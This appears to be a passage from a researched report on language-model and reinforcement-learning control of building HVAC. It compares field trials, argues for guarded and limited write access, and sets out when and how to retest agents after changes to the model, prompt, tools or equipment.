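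Conventional methods have somewhat better field evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes BCOOLER, a reinforcement-learning controller that ran two real chiller plants in live comparisons of about three months each. It used 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's existing controls and kept to the comfort limits about as often. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month office trial in which model predictive control cut heating and cooling energy by 40%. They also cite a simulated office in which ChatGPT saved 16.8% and reinforcement learning saved 24.1%, although the ChatGPT model dates from 2023.

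The argument for limited writes is that a guard can limit the harm from mistakes, whereas people who must approve every small change soon stop reading what they approve. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as a "fallible operator". The agent chooses a routine and supplies values within limits, and ordinary code determines the sequence of operations. Joo and Kim's live runs are the main field evidence for this position. *ThermoLLM* goes further, concluding from earlier studies, including Yokohama, that control by language models is "already highly feasible".

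| Trial | Setting | What the software could write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues, language model | Real office of 322 square metres, about seven and a half weeks | Apparently nothing directly: occupants applied its setpoints | Up to 47.9% less energy, up to 26.4% better comfort |
| Joo and Kim, language models | Real air-conditioning plant for a test chamber, 14 runs | One setpoint per run, through a guard | Target reached in 12 runs |
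| BCOOLER, reinforcement learning | Two real chiller plants, about three months each | Chiller-plant controls, within constraints | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Ali and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 104 units in a real hotel, since September 2026 | Nothing yet | No measured effect on comfort or energy yet |

The Yokohama result is the most impressive, but it supports advice at least as well as direct control. It also comes from only one room, with seven air-conditioning units and about 19 people. The researchers compared the room with its own normal operation, using regression to adjust for weather and occupancy. The savings in the table come from buildings with different starting points, so they can't show which method is best.

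The review is limited because one person classified all the studies, most of the studies used models that are now old, and it ended too early to include Joo and Kim's trial. Neubauer and colleagues say their ratings describe current evidence, not permanent limits, but they argue that changing the ratings requires field tests and not just better models. They also acknowledge that model predictive control and reinforcement learning have had few demonstrations in real buildings compared with simulations.

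The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the review treats comfort setpoints as low-risk even when a model changes them without approval. It objects that the four studies in which models did this lack field evidence. A three-month trial on one zone would begin to provide some, and the guard would limit the worst outcome. The review's position is much stronger for chillers and central setpoints, because conventional methods have worked there in the field and a language model's mistakes would affect the whole building.

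An owner can also combine the two approaches. For pre-cooling, the language model reads the calendar and reports that 180 people will arrive on floor 6 at 14:00, and a conventional controller decides how much to cool and when. This would use the model's ability to read text without giving it write access. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on two simulated chemical processes. Language-model agents proposed how to recover from a fault, and fixed checks compared each proposal with the plant's interlocks and operating limits. If no proposal passed in time, a separate safety system took over.

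### When to test again

Changes that look minor can alter an agent's behaviour. When Sawada and colleagues added occupants' comments to the prompt in their early GPT-4 experiment, all four valve settings changed. The coldest room, which had been getting more cooling than a warmer one, now got the least. This change was an improvement, but another could make the agent worse.

An agent's tools affect its performance as much as its prompt does. Joo and Kim gave the same models information about the plant either as text in the prompt or through search tools. The largest model scored about the same both ways. With the tools, the smallest model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it gave no answer in 13 of 27 trials.

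Results from one type of equipment may not apply to another. Neubauer and colleagues describe a fault-finding model that was almost perfect on air handlers but needed separate training for chillers.

| What changed | What to test | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its version | All tests of the agent; the count of good commands returns to zero | Replay |
| The prompt | The replay cases and simulation, then a shorter period of drafts | Replay |
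| A tool | The replay cases, plus the limits if the tool can write or run code | Replay |
| Equipment, control sequences or a room's use | The limits on the affected points, and the simulator | Drafts, for those points only |
| The gateway's code or settings | Every limit | No writes until the limits pass; the agent's record still stands |

A shadow period is worth running even after a small upgrade. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI components using robot-like agents, and shadow running found faults that isolated tests had missed. In each round, these included about 17 cases in which the component had drifted from its policy and 8 in which it retried actions erratically.

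The owner's contract should require notice before the supplier changes the model, and the gateway can suspend the agent's write access when the reported version changes. Because a provider could change the model without changing its name, the agent should also repeat about twenty fixed replay cases every week. A sudden shift in its answers would be a reason to return it to drafting while someone investigates.

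The newer version of Ali and colleagues' controller retrains every night on the building's own data, so by morning it may differ from the version that passed the previous day's tests. The researchers score each new version on data from Sundays that they kept out of its training, limit how far it can depart from the version already in use, and can restore the old one by copying a file. An owner who allows this kind of learning needs to automate the retesting too, because no engineer will repeat it by hand every morning.
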